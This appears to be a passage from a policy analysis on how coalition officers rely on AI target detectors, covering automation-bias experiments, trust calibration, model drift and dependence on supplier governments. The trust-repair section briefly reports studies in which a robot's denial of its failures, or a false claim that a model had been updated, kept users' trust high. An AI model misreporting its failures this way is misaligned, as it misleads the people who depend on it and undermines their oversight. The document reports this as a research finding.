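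The main experiment on a military task used civilians. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Participants had to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had 7 or 10 seconds to judge each of ten aircraft. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing.

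Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched their answers after its advice 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with somewhat more, and fell to 16% among those with the most. The researchers concluded that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. That is plausible, but these rates combine good switches with bad ones. Skill at the task mattered too. People who got every practice round right switched 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

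Kahn and colleagues gave the West Point cadets the same test in 2025 and compared them with people from the earlier survey who were 25 or under and had some university education. In the easier rounds, participants could check the advice against the picture. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all these rounds, including those where the advice was right, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. When only the rounds with wrong advice are counted, it misled the cadets in about 8% and the comparison group in about 18%, after adjusting for differences such as skill and age.

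Kahn and colleagues also reported that the two groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44% and 45% of rounds. This result is doubtful because the analysis appears to include rounds where the AI and the cadet already agreed. They say they analyzed only rounds where the advice contradicted the participant's first answer, but the analysis covers 516 rounds, nearly all the easy rounds with AI advice (236 cadets played five easy rounds each and received AI advice in 44% of them, which makes about 519). If so, a cadet who was right from the start and kept that answer would count as rejecting good advice.

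The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, while the description made almost no difference to the young civilians. Paying attention to testing is sensible when the description is true, but in this experiment the description had no connection with accuracy, because the researchers made the advice right or wrong at random. Officers trained to look for evidence of testing may be easier to reassure with a label that has no good test behind it.

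### Delegation and time pressure

Sometimes a staff must decide whether to let a system act before anyone sees its output, for example by letting a detector send out drones on its own. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied both this kind of delegation and ordinary advice in a live quiz tournament, where 23 experienced competitors played in teams with AI agents.

For some questions, each team gave a first answer, saw the answers of two AIs and then gave a final answer. The first answers were right 43% of the time and the final answers 82%. Always picking the better of the two AIs would have given 78%. Teams gave up a right answer for an AI's wrong one in 1.7% of the cases where that could happen, and failed to adopt a right AI answer in 3.9%. But when one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the other AI's right answer 64.5% of the time. In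 a coalition, an officer whose wrong hunch matched the output of one partner's system could similarly ignore the correct output of another partner's system.

With practice, the teams got better at judging which AI was right when the two disagreed. They chose correctly 27% of the time early in the tournament and 75% later. In another part of the game, an AI could answer without asking its team, and the team could withdraw this delegation by silencing it for the remaining questions. Eight of the nine teams gained points by silencing an AI, but 73% of these decisions came later than would have been ideal in hindsight. The players saw each mistake within moments, so a staff that learns weeks later which flags were wrong will probably take longer to withdraw a bad detector.

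Time pressure may make wrong advice harder to resist. *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 17 people searched for targets from a simulated drone while a coloured marker showed an AI's judgement of each object. People were right 50% of the time when a fast AI was wrong, and 61% of the time when a slower AI was wrong. However, the slower AI was also more accurate, so the experiment can't show whether speed caused the difference.

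The researchers also combined the individual answers to simulate teams of eight. When the fast AI was wrong, these teams were right only 74% of the time, because the same marker had misled many of their members. Asking officers from eight countries to approve a strike is therefore a weaker safeguard than it appears if all of them have seen the same wrong flag.

### How far civilian results carry over

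Civilian experiments can show which mistakes people make, but they are much less reliable for predicting how often officers will make them. The West Point results suggest that civilians could make errors more than twice as often as military participants, even on an identical task. The cadets' error rate may not match that of officers either, because cadets are less experienced and no lives were at stake in the experiment.

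How often the advice is wrong also matters. In the aircraft experiments it was wrong about half the time, and no coalition would keep using a detector that was wrong that often. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more errors of this kind when automation is always highly accurate than when its accuracy varies. Officers who work with a good detector for months could therefore be less alert to its mistakes than the participants in these experiments.

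The quiz tournament's AI agents used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now well out of date, so its scores are a poor guide to current systems. The players' tendency to believe whichever AI agreed with them depends less on which models were used.

### The DASH trials

The closest thing to a coalition test is a series of US Air Force experiments called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Air battle managers, who direct aircraft in combat, took part in the first, held in Las Vegas in April 2025 (AFCEA, *Air Force Accelerates Battlefield Decisions With Human-Machine Teaming*). In the second, in July, software recommended weapons to use against each target in less than ten seconds and was about as accurate as people, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). The organisers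 also compared people working alone with people using the software, but the article gives no separate scores for the two.

In September 2025, Canadian and British operators joined the third sprint, which tested tools for drafting courses of action. Henley (2026) reported in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people took about 19 minutes to draft plans, 48% of which were viable and tactically valid. The tools took less than a minute, and 97% of the plans from the best ones met that standard. These percentages compare the best tools with ordinary human performance. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that at least one of the tools made fewer errors than people, which does not show whether the others did too.

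These figures measure what the tools and the people produced separately, so they don't show whether operators rejected the 3% of bad plans or spoiled some of the good ones. The evidence on trust is participants' own accounts. An American lieutenant, Ashley Nguyen, arrived sceptical and came to trust the tools after finding that some outputs were "about 80% solutions". Henley wrote that trust steadily increased, but that is an improvement only if people trusted the tools too little before.

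The organisers kept classification barriers low so that allies could take part, but this removed one of the main difficulties of a real coalition, where C might receive a plan without the intelligence behind it. Henley's account also gives no separate results for the three nationalities.

### Nationality, training or information

Horowitz and Kahn collected data in nine countries and allowed for national differences in their analysis, but they did not report how the countries compared, so their results can't show whether Japanese participants, for example, followed AI advice less often than Americans. The National Interest's figures on public trust in India, Turkey and Japan measure attitudes, and attitudes revealed little about who would follow wrong advice in the West Point study.

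The West Point study can't isolate the effect of training either. The cadets knew more about AI than the civilians and did better in the practice rounds, getting 77% right compared with 52%. But they also all attended an American academy, were mostly men, and took the test three years later. Kahn and colleagues think training probably helped, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. In the nine-country survey, experience with AI made a difference, though not a steady one, since people with a little experience switched more than those with none.

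Apparent national differences may also come from what each country can see. If C's officers ignore more good flags than A's do, the cause could be C's military culture, or it could be that A's officers can see the image and C's can't. These causes need different remedies, and a good exercise can distinguish between them.

### A coalition exercise with planted errors

Suppose A, B and C each send 12 officers to judge the same 100 trucks, using images made for the exercise to avoid secrecy restrictions. The organisers know which trucks are launchers. Each officer gets only the information that their country would receive in an operation. A's officers see the image and the box around the suspected launch tube, B's learn that the source is a satellite radar, and C's see the label. All the officers also receive invented reports from their own informants and drones. Without these reports, C's officers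 could base their first judgement only on the base rate.

For each truck, officers first write down the probability that it is a launcher. Then they see the system's assessment, give a new probability and decide whether to strike, send a drone or leave the truck alone. Because A and C have different thresholds, the organisers should compare the probabilities separately from the decisions.

The planted errors should resemble the system's real ones:

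- a crane that the detector flags as a launcher;
- a launcher that it fails to flag;
- a report that seems to confirm a flag but comes from the same image;
- a correct flag for a truck that has since driven away.

Launchers that the system fails to flag need special attention, because the aircraft experiments couldn't test whether people act when a system gives no warning. Officers in the exercise should be free to report a truck that the system has ignored.

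Planting many errors would produce more data, but officers who expect frequent errors will be unusually alert. In A's test one flag in three was wrong, so the exercise needs few extra false alarms. Missed launchers are much rarer, at about one in 87 unflagged trucks. The organisers could run most of the exercise at realistic error rates, then add a round with more misses and report its results separately. They could also vary the time limit while keeping the system's accuracy the same, which Baker and colleagues did not do.

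Half of A's officers should work with only the information C receives, and some of C's officers should see everything A's officers see. The organisers can then separate the effect of information from that of training by comparing officers from different countries who have the same evidence.

| Result | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Officers follow the system too often, or too seldom, in most kinds of case | Wrong overall level of reliance | Instructions on when to follow it |
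| They follow it about the right number of times but in the wrong cases | Difficulty telling good advice from bad | Evidence beside each flag, and practice with feedback |
| A's officers do as badly as C's when they see only what C sees | Missing information | What A releases |
| C's officers do worse than A's with the same information | Training, experience or national procedures | C's preparation |

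With only 12 officers per country, the organisers should treat small differences as tentative and check them in the next exercise. Twelve judgements of the same truck are also not independent, because a confusing picture may mislead everyone.

The exercise can also train the officers. Gonzalez and colleagues cite research in which clinical teams using AI outperformed both people alone and AI alone when team members had learned to question the AI and it supplied evidence for its outputs. Officers could learn the right answers after each round, discuss why they followed any incorrect flags, and then judge new trucks. Improvement on those trucks would be better evidence that the training worked than a questionnaire about its usefulness. Longer tests are needed to see whether officers regain trust in the system after seeing it fail.

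All three governments should agree to the planted errors beforehand, and officers should know that some errors will be planted, but not which ones. The organisers must also keep the false flags off the operational network. If C discovered that A had secretly sent it false flags, even for training, C would have good reason to doubt real flags.

### Whether calibrated trust is the right goal

Such an exercise works because each truck either is a launcher or isn't. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) argue that researchers have stretched trust calibration well beyond problems of this kind. Trust calibration suits what decision theorists call small-world problems, in which people know the options and the possible outcomes. In large-world problems they don't, and even the goal may be unclear.

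Benk and Sokol give the example of a hiker who asks an AI which of two paths to take in fog as a storm approaches. The AI correctly recommends the shorter one. The hiker takes it, finds no shelter from the rain, slips and suffers a head injury. Trust in the AI was well calibrated on distance, but nobody had asked whether the hiker should wait, turn back or find shelter. A coalition staff could make the same mistake if it carefully checked whether a proposed strike would hit its target but didn't discuss whether the strike served the operation's purpose.

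A better definition of calibration, such as the one Guo and colleagues provide, isn't enough. Benk and Sokol rightly point out that this method works only after someone has settled the options and decided how to score them. Like a test range, the 100-case method can't score a tool that proposes campaign plans, because nobody carries out the rejected plans.

But large decisions usually depend on smaller questions that do have answers, such as whether the truck is a launcher or whether the aircraft have enough fuel. A staff that relies on wrong answers to these questions can fail even if it has discussed its goals well. Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems. They also admit that judging a decision by its process is difficult, since few people would call the hiker's choice a success.

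Coalitions can therefore use the 100-case test for detectors and for the parts of a plan they can check. To test how staff judge a whole plan, an exercise could include a proposal whose details are all sound but which ignores one partner's national caveat or achieves the wrong objective. Observers could record whether anyone noticed the flaw and whether the staff considered an option the system had not proposed.

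## Keeping reliance right after updates, errors and lost data

An exercise shows how officers rely on the system as it was that week. Later, A may install a new model, the enemy may repaint its launchers, or a sensor may drop out. Officers who keep the same habits will then trust the system too much or too little. The monitoring procedure below is an untested proposal. The experiments on correcting misplaced trust were done outside coalitions, mostly with civilians.

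### How a good estimate goes out of date

A more accurate model can make its users' decisions worse. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, showed this with an online game in which paid workers sorted objects with advice from an AI called Marvin. Accepting Marvin's answer earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 if it was wrong. Working out the answer without Marvin neither earned nor lost money. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so workers could expect to profit only by learning which objects it got wrong, such as blue squares.

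Halfway through the 150 objects, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. Workers did better if the new version made no new errors. When it did make new errors, they did worse than workers whose Marvin had stayed at 80%.

The same could happen with the truck detector. Suppose version 3 finds 90 of 100 launchers, including all 40 parked on open roads. Version 4 finds 93. It picks up nine that version 3 missed but misses six of the 40 on open roads. C's patrols have learned to treat an unflagged truck on an open road as safe, but with version 4 it may be a launcher.

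Bansal and colleagues measure this with a compatibility score, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. Here it is 84 out of 90 launchers, or 93%. The score was only 40% when the researchers retrained a model to predict deaths in hospital using 5,000 cases instead of 200, even though its overall performance improved. Developers can penalise new errors during training, often with little loss of accuracy at first. Otherwise, allied officers may have to relearn a detector's weaknesses repeatedly, because the Pentagon aims to field new models within 30 days of their release.

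Conditions can also change while the model stays the same. Tomsett and colleagues expect adversaries to manipulate data and change their camouflage, and coalitions to have too little time to label new data for retraining. The AI tools available to an analyst will also vary with location and the state of the network, so a data feed can disappear without anyone deciding to withdraw it.

### When a sensor drops out

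In a variant of the truck example, the detector uses A's radar and infrared images from B's aircraft, and it needs both to achieve the error rates in A's file. B then sends the aircraft on another mission. The detector keeps running on radar alone, and C's screen looks the same.

Suppose the loss cuts detection from 90% to 70% and doubles false alarms from 5% to 10%. Among 1,000 trucks, 100 of them launchers:

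| | Both feeds | Radar only |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers flagged | 90 | 70 |
| Other trucks flagged | 45 | 90 |
| Share of flags that are right | 67% | 44% |
| Launchers among unflagged trucks | 1 in 87 | 1 in 28 |
| Probability if an independent report with a ratio of 6 supports the flag | 92% | 82% |

A flag alone doesn't change the decisions about strikes. A still strikes, because 44% is above its threshold of 20%, and C still holds back. The danger for C is in the last row, where it would strike at what it believes is 92%, when the true figure is 82% and striking has about twice the expected harm of holding back. C's troops would also run into three times as many launchers among the trucks they thought were safe.

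The number of flags rises from 135 to 160. An analyst who still used the old error rates to estimate the number of launchers from the share of trucks flagged would conclude that 13% of trucks are launchers instead of 10%, and would mistake the loss of a sensor for an enemy build-up.

B's reason makes no difference to this arithmetic, which would be the same if B's government had withdrawn the feed for political reasons.

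### A procedure for noticing

Partners can combine three ways of detecting a change, because each misses something:

| Change | Version register | Rerun of a fixed test | Outcome reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | Shows it at once | Measures the effect | Show it slowly |
| Lost feed | Shows it only if the register lists feeds | Measures it only if the test leaves out the lost feed | Show it slowly |
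| New enemy camouflage | Misses it | Misses it | Show it slowly |

All partners should be able to see the version register. For each area, it should list the model, the live data feeds, the alert setting and the date of the last test. NATO's planned drone badge covers only the configuration tested, and an assurance file should have the same limit. If B does not want to reveal that its aircraft are elsewhere, the register could show "configuration 3b" with its error rates, without naming the missing feed.

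After every change, A should rerun the detector on the same 1,000 trucks. Because the images don't change, any drop in the score comes from the system and not from a different sample. But the saved images include B's infrared pictures. After the aircraft leave, a rerun that includes those pictures would still give the old 90%, so the testers have to remove any data the live system no longer receives.

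Outcome reports record which flags proved right. Partners should pick some of the flags to check at random, since officers tend to check the ones they already doubt. Partners should also check some unflagged trucks, although it would take hundreds of checks to notice a rise in misses from 1 in 87 to 1 in 28.

The partners then need to agree limits. Suppose they review the flags in batches of 30, of which about 20 should be right in normal conditions. If they issue a warning when 15 or fewer are right, they would warn needlessly in about 4% of batches and catch the lost sensor in the first full batch 81% of the time. If they suspend use at 12 or fewer, they would suspend needlessly in about one batch in 400, but would catch the loss in the first full batch only 41% of the time. These limits assume that one truck in ten is a launcher, so a sector with fewer launchers needs its own. The register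 and the test matter because, at three checks a day, a batch takes ten days.

Someone must also have the power to suspend the use of flags for strikes. This could be a duty officer on each shift, who wouldn't have to ask A or any capital first and could still let staff use flags to send out drones. A's commander shouldn't hold this power alone, since neither 67% nor 44% would change A's own decision. A could still strike on its national authority, but its partners would know that it was using a suspended system. Lifting the suspension should require a new test.

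### An error that only one partner can see

Suppose A learns from an intercepted call that one of last week's flagged trucks was carrying a dummy launch tube. A may reveal the intercept if it describes the case.

One more false alarm hardly changes the error rate. Instead of 90 correct flags out of 135, there are 90 out of 136, or 66%. The error matters much more if the enemy has begun fitting dummy tubes to many trucks. So A should first work out whether it has found an ordinary mistake or a new kind of mistake, and then decide what to release:

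| What A shares | What partners can do with it | What it may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The whole case | Check A's conclusion | The intercept |
| The kind of mistake | Doubt the right flags | That A has discovered the trick |
| Totals, such as "22 of 40 checked flags were right" | Update the rate for all flags | The case, if the total changes just after it |
| A lower probability, without reasons | Apply their own thresholds | That A has learned something |
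| A restaged example for the fixed test | Test later versions too | The kind of mistake |

Totals are the easiest to release, and A can hide the individual case by publishing them in delayed batches. But they come too late to warn partners about a new trick, and they average its effect over every flag. Lowering the probability is faster. If A lowers it only for the trucks that might carry dummies, partners can keep relying on the rest. They have to trust A that the change is justified, but a cleared officer from one partner could confirm that the evidence supports it. In most cases, A should lower the probability immediately and tell partners the kind of mistake once it can.

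C has the same problem if its drone finds that a flagged truck is a timber lorry but C doesn't want to reveal where its drones fly. Keeping quiet is worse for everyone, because other partners will keep using the wrong flag. In the Curveball affair, American analysts kept using a fabricator's report that nobody had withdrawn.

### Prompting people who rely too much

Even a correct warning may not change what officers do. In Okamura and Yamada (2020), *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, members of the public used a simulated drone to look for potholes. At each checkpoint they could accept the drone's automatic inspection or examine the picture themselves. The automatic inspection was right 90% of the time before a storm began and 50% of the time afterwards. People who examined the picture themselves were right more than 80% of the time in both conditions.

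The screen always showed the drone's reliability. Yet without a prompt, people inspected by hand only slightly more often in the storm (22% of cases versus 15%), and the difference could be due to chance.

Other participants saw a cue when the software inferred from their choices that they trusted the drone too much. The cue appeared if someone chose the automatic inspection when a person would do better, and had done so at least once at the previous two checkpoints. The most effective cue was the sentence "This choice might not be a good idea," which raised manual inspections from 17% to 63%. A red warning triangle, a falling tone and a cartoon drone had weaker effects.

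During the storm, the people who saw the sentence were also better at telling potholes from clear road than the people without prompts. Their overall accuracy was 72%, compared with 60% for those without prompts, but accuracy didn't differ significantly among the five groups. The analysis covers only 116 of the 194 people who started, because the rest didn't inspect enough checkpoints in time.

Manual inspection was the better choice throughout the storm, so any message that pushed people towards it would have helped. An officer looking at flags has to decide which ones to doubt, which is harder. The software also had the information that the drone had become less reliable. If nobody had updated C's software to account for B's missing aircraft, it would still use the old error rates and might prompt a sensibly doubtful officer to trust the flags more.

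Constant prompts add to people's workload, so later researchers tried to show fewer. *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction* (2023) tested software that predicts whether a person will rely on the AI with and without a cue, and shows the cue only when it should help. Decisions got worse when the researchers dropped cues at random, but using the software to choose which cues to show largely avoided that decline.

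In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) adapted an AI's advice to each person's trust in it. Laypeople answered science questions and doctors diagnosed invented patients. After each case, they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower.

When people's trust was low, they saw reasons for the AI's answer, and when it was high, they saw reasons the answer might be wrong. This reduced wrong reliance by up to 38% and improved accuracy by up to 20% at those moments. Showing the same explanations all the time helped less and sometimes did harm. A forced ten-second pause also helped people who trusted the AI too much.

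Officers rarely learn the right answer within seconds, and they won't rate their trust after every flag. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from each person's past decisions and outcomes, but did poorly at identifying moments of high or low trust. High trust may also be deserved. In a coalition, C should control any prompts its officers see, because software from A that shows them stronger arguments whenever they have doubts would look a lot like persuasion.

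A more ambitious approach is to estimate both the user's trust and the system's reliability, and warn the user when they diverge. In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a chatbot that does this and logged 144 steps in 15 sessions on hiring, finance and law. In all six cases of excessive trust where the researchers observed a correction, it narrowed the gap. But the warnings did not track risk, even though riskier tasks had stricter thresholds. The reliability estimate also started from a general benchmark instead of evidence about the task, as if C had used A's desert results in a forest.

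### Whether repairing trust repairs judgement

After a visible failure, the usual worry is that people will stop using a system that is still useful. Researchers have tried to repair trust with apologies, explanations, promises and denials. A University of Michigan analysis of 22 studies of robots, with 3,763 participants, found that these have a real but very small effect, with apologies and explanations working best. Connor Esterwood, who co-wrote the analysis, called the effect "not practically meaningful" (Hindi, 2025, *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*).

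Trust is harder to repair after repeated failures. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) describes an experiment by Esterwood and Lionel Robert in which no repair strategy fully restored trust after three failures. *When Robots Say No* (2025) notes that the failures may have come too quickly for trust to recover in between.

Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt (2022), in *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, ran the same experiment with 64 civilians and 65 military participants. Participants watched videos of a house search in which a small drone advised them whether it was safe to go on. On the second floor it gave the all-clear, but they then came upon a thief or a smoking bomb. Half of the participants heard the drone explain the fault and say "I am sorry".

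On a six-point scale, average trust fell from 4.45 to 2.73 among civilians, then rose to 3.29. Among military participants, it fell from 4.19 to 2.71, then rose to 3.43. The apology more than doubled the civilians' recovery, from 0.34 to 0.80 points, but had no significant effect on the military group. Stating a level of certainty, such as "70%", reduced the fall in trust only among civilians. Some military participants said that "I was wrong" would be normal in their work, but "I am sorry" is uncommon. Kox and colleagues analysed the two groups separately, so the results don't prove that soldiers and civilians respond differently.

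The experiment can't show whether either group came to rely on the drone more accurately, because participants only rated their trust and never chose whether to follow its advice. When they gave the final rating, they didn't yet know whether the drone's latest advice was right. The apology therefore raised civilians' trust without any new evidence that it had improved.

A false claim of improvement can do the same. Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, had 300 people judge an AI's labels for familiar and unfamiliar shapes or animals. The AI's accuracy was 80%, then 20%, then 80% again. Before the last phase, some participants read that the developers had updated the model. Their trust rose above its original level, although the AI was no more accurate for them than for everyone else. People did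 no better than guessing when they judged the unfamiliar items, so they relied on how the AI had done on the familiar item just before. C's officers may similarly judge flags in the hills by the ones they can check in the desert.

A notice that A has installed version 4 may raise trust before anyone has tested that version. The register should list it as "not yet tested" until the test results are in.

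Dishonesty can preserve trust. Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, studied when people let a robot work alone. Long explanations best restored trust after a failure, but denial best prevented its loss. A supplying partner might also be tempted to pass off a deliberate decision as a fault. In *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025), people forgave a partner that had failed to detect a threat. When the partner had knowingly taken a risky route, its explanation restored their belief in its ability but not in its goodwill or integrity. If B withdrew its aircraft on purpose and called it a malfunction, C's trust would recover faster as long as C didn't discover the lie.

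A coalition should therefore judge a repair by the decisions officers make after it. Once A has explained the fault, fixed it and rerun the detector's test, officers should repeat the 100-truck reliance test with new cases. The repair has worked if they follow correct flags and reject wrong ones as often as they did before the failure. Following more flags of both kinds would mean the repair had only raised their trust.

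Sometimes it is better not to restore trust. In *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, Webb and Hunt (2026) argue that teams should also lower trust when a robot no longer suits its task, or take more control so that the task requires less trust. For example, while B's aircraft are away, C could check every flag with a drone before considering a strike.

### How trust spreads between partners

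Officers also form their views of a system from what colleagues tell them. Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *TIP*, a model of trust inference and propagation, describe this mathematically. Each person has a total of good experiences, *g*, and bad experiences, *b*, with a machine, and their expected trust is *g ÷ (g + b)*. Working with the machine adds to *g* when it succeeds and to *b* when it fails. A colleague's opinion also adds to one of them:

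*amount added = weight × trust in the colleague × gap between the two views*

The amount goes into *g* if the colleague trusts the machine more than the listener does, and into *b* if the colleague trusts it less.

Suppose an officer in C has *g* = 8 and *b* = 4, and so trusts the flags at 67%. That was right until the sensor dropped out. An officer in B has been checking flags since then and trusts them at 44%, which is now correct. C's officer trusts this colleague at 0.8, the weight is 10, and the gap between the two officers' trust in the flags is 0.23. Hearing the colleague's view therefore adds 10 × 0.8 × 0.23, or about 1.8, to *b*, which lowers the C officer's trust in the flags to 58%. Hearing the same view again lowers it to 54%.

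But if B's officer has seen only a few flags, all correct by luck, and reports 95%, C's trust rises to 72%, even further from the truth. The more C trusts B, the more B's mistake distorts C's estimate.

The researchers tested the model on 15 pairs of people who searched for threats with two drones, one 90% accurate and the other 60%. After each of 15 sessions, the partners told each other how much they trusted the drone they had just used. The model's typical error in matching people's trust was 0.057 for the better drone and 0.082 for the worse one, on a scale from 0 to 1. A version that ignored colleagues' opinions had errors of 0.085 and 0.107. Some of the full model's advantage is automatic, because it had more parameters to fit to the same data.

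The model also assumes that people report their trust truthfully, but a government promoting its own system may not. It describes how people respond to opinions, not how they should. For example, if A praises the detector and B repeats the praise without having used it, C's trust rises twice because of one opinion.

Partners can avoid much of this by exchanging counts instead of opinions. If a partner reports "Since Monday, 13 of 30 flags in the desert were right, configuration 3b", C can check the count against its own records and compare it with the agreed limits. C can also see that its own 8 good and 4 bad experiences date from before the sensor was lost, so it should leave them out of the new estimate.

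## Deciding how far to depend on the supplying country

C can count correct flags to learn how well the detector works. The counts don't show whether A passes on every flag or will still be sending them next month, since both depend on A's government rather than on the detector's accuracy.

The evidence on how supplying governments behave comes from real alliances and partnerships, but much of it is press reports and statements by people with something to sell or defend. The cut-offs described below affected intelligence, satellite links and commercial AI models, so they are only a rough guide to what would happen with a coalition's detector.

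### Accuracy, honesty and access

Suppose C's observer watches A's detector find 90 of 100 launchers in an open test. A then secretly holds back all the flags from one border district because it fears that C would strike there. The test result is still true, and the flags C does receive are right as often as before, but C now thinks the district has no launchers.

An honest partner can also supply a poor detector, if its testers never tried it in a forest. A partner can cut off access to an accurate system that it has described truthfully, perhaps to put pressure on an ally. Continued access doesn't prove that a partner is honest either, since a country that is manipulating its partners' view of the war has good reason to keep sending them flags.

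| Question | Evidence that helps | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Is the system accurate? | Tests on trucks that C has identified by other means | Whether A forwards every flag |
| Is A honest about it? | What A told C, compared with what C later found out for itself | Whether A will keep sharing |
| Will access continue? | A's laws, its past suspensions, and who runs the servers and feeds | Whether the flags are right |

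Allies have all of these worries when they deal with the United States. *Improving U.S. Cooperation with Allies and Partners*, an October 2025 CSIS study by Byman, Park and Jones, draws on interviews and workshops with more than 100 officials and experts. It describes five kinds of obstacle to American intelligence sharing: distrust, fear of losing autonomy, security, incompatible systems and bureaucracy in Washington. Some allies doubt American honesty, suspecting that the United States selects what it shares in order to steer them. Others fear relying on intelligence they could not replace.

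A report may be missing because of security, incompatible systems or bureaucracy, so C shouldn't treat every gap as manipulation. Most of the interviewees are anonymous, and their accounts show which worries are common but not how often they are justified.

### Losing access at short notice

In early March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine, days after Presidents Trump and Zelenskyy argued in the Oval Office. *Improving U.S. Intelligence Sharing With Allies and Partners* (Byman, 2025) argued at the time that Washington should have been sharing more. The pause lasted about a week, until the two governments announced its end in a joint statement on 11 March. The Atlantic Council's *Without allies and partners, the US risks being alienated* argued that the damage outlasted the pause, because Ukraine and its allies now know that Washington can withdraw intelligence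 at any time.

The threat returned in October 2026. Zelenskyy said in an interview that Washington had threatened to halt intelligence sharing unless Ukraine stopped striking Russian oil refineries, but had not yet halted it (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Zelenskyy confirms Washington threatened to halt intelligence sharing*, 2026). A day later, Ukrainian officials said the United States appeared to have stopped sharing some kinds of key intelligence (Livingstone, *Ukrainian officials blame Pentagon for withholding life-saving intel from Kyiv*, 2026).

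That same week, Ukraine reported trouble with Starshield, the military version of SpaceX's Starlink satellite service. The receivers stopped working on fast-moving objects, and then worked only at speeds up to 160 kilometres an hour. Interceptor drones that flew faster lost contact with their operators and couldn't catch Russian attack drones. The limit was still in force in mid-November, according to the Associated Press's *Zelenskyy Says Starshield Restrictions Threaten Ukraine's Energy Defenses Ahead of Winter* (2026).

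It is unclear who limited Ukraine's use of Starshield. *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, cites two American officials and a Western one for that claim. A senior US official replied that the president had never made such a request. SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that the US military or the president decides any limits, while Zelenskyy said that SpaceX appeared to have imposed these. A partner in Ukraine's position can lose part of a service without knowing whom to ask to restore it.

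Access to commercial AI models can end just as quickly. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, to stop foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company believed the government had learned of a way around the models' safeguards.

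Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. The controls treated giving someone access to a model as exporting it, a legal theory that Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* describes as novel. The Commerce Department exempted some trusted partners from the Mythos 5 controls on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

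A contract with the company would not have protected an ally, because the order came from the company's government. A model running on the ally's own servers would presumably have kept working.

A supplying country can also have a dispute with its own suppliers. In March 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, moved to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk after contract talks failed, and the company sued (Ghaffary and Eastland, *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*). If a similar dispute forced A to replace a company's model, C would start receiving flags from a different system even though it had no part in the dispute.

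Allies can also withhold intelligence from the United States. In November 2025 CNN reported that Britain had stopped sharing some intelligence about suspected drug boats in the Caribbean because it considered American strikes on them illegal. The US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called the story false. If the report was true, a shared detector could lose a country's data feed whenever that country objects to how a partner is using the results.

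These cases show that a government can withdraw access within hours, for reasons unrelated to the quality of the intelligence or the model. They don't show that the United States would cut off NATO, since Ukraine is not a member and Anthropic's shutdown affected Americans as well.

### The argument over NATO's American supplier

NATO says it controls its own version of Maven. Colonel David described it as "NATO sovereign-owned with NATO data on NATO servers in NATO data centres", according to Janes. In October 2026 Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's business in Britain and Europe, said that neither the company nor the US government could switch the system off remotely. Exame's *Palantir diz que não pode desligar IA que desenvolveu* (2026) pointed out that this is the company's assurance, not an independent technical finding.

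Neither statement makes clear who controls updates. NATO's data engineers and programmers have joined the work on the system, which should help the alliance maintain it. But even a platform that nobody can switch off can become useless. If A stops sending radar images, the detector will still run on NATO's servers but will have nothing to examine. It will also keep looking for launchers painted as they were last year if the updates stop.

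The French army has objected publicly. General Patrick Justel, its deputy chief of staff, asked whether France should "adopt Maven blindly", and said Maven had not integrated NATO's Federated Mission Networking standards for connecting national networks. Palantir replied that the system complies with the principles of those standards and that it was working towards certification. A NATO spokesperson said Maven allows interoperability and nations are free to choose their own systems, according to Defense News' *France to test its own AI-powered battlefield command in June NATO exercise* (2026).

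Germany objects mainly to outsiders handling its data. Vice Admiral Thomas Daum, who leads the German military's cyber force, said Germany already uses analysis that NATO and some allies produce with Maven. But he found it hard to imagine giving a private American company access to national databases, Digital Today reported. This compromise is understandable, but the analysis Germany relies on may be less accurate because Maven produces it without German data.

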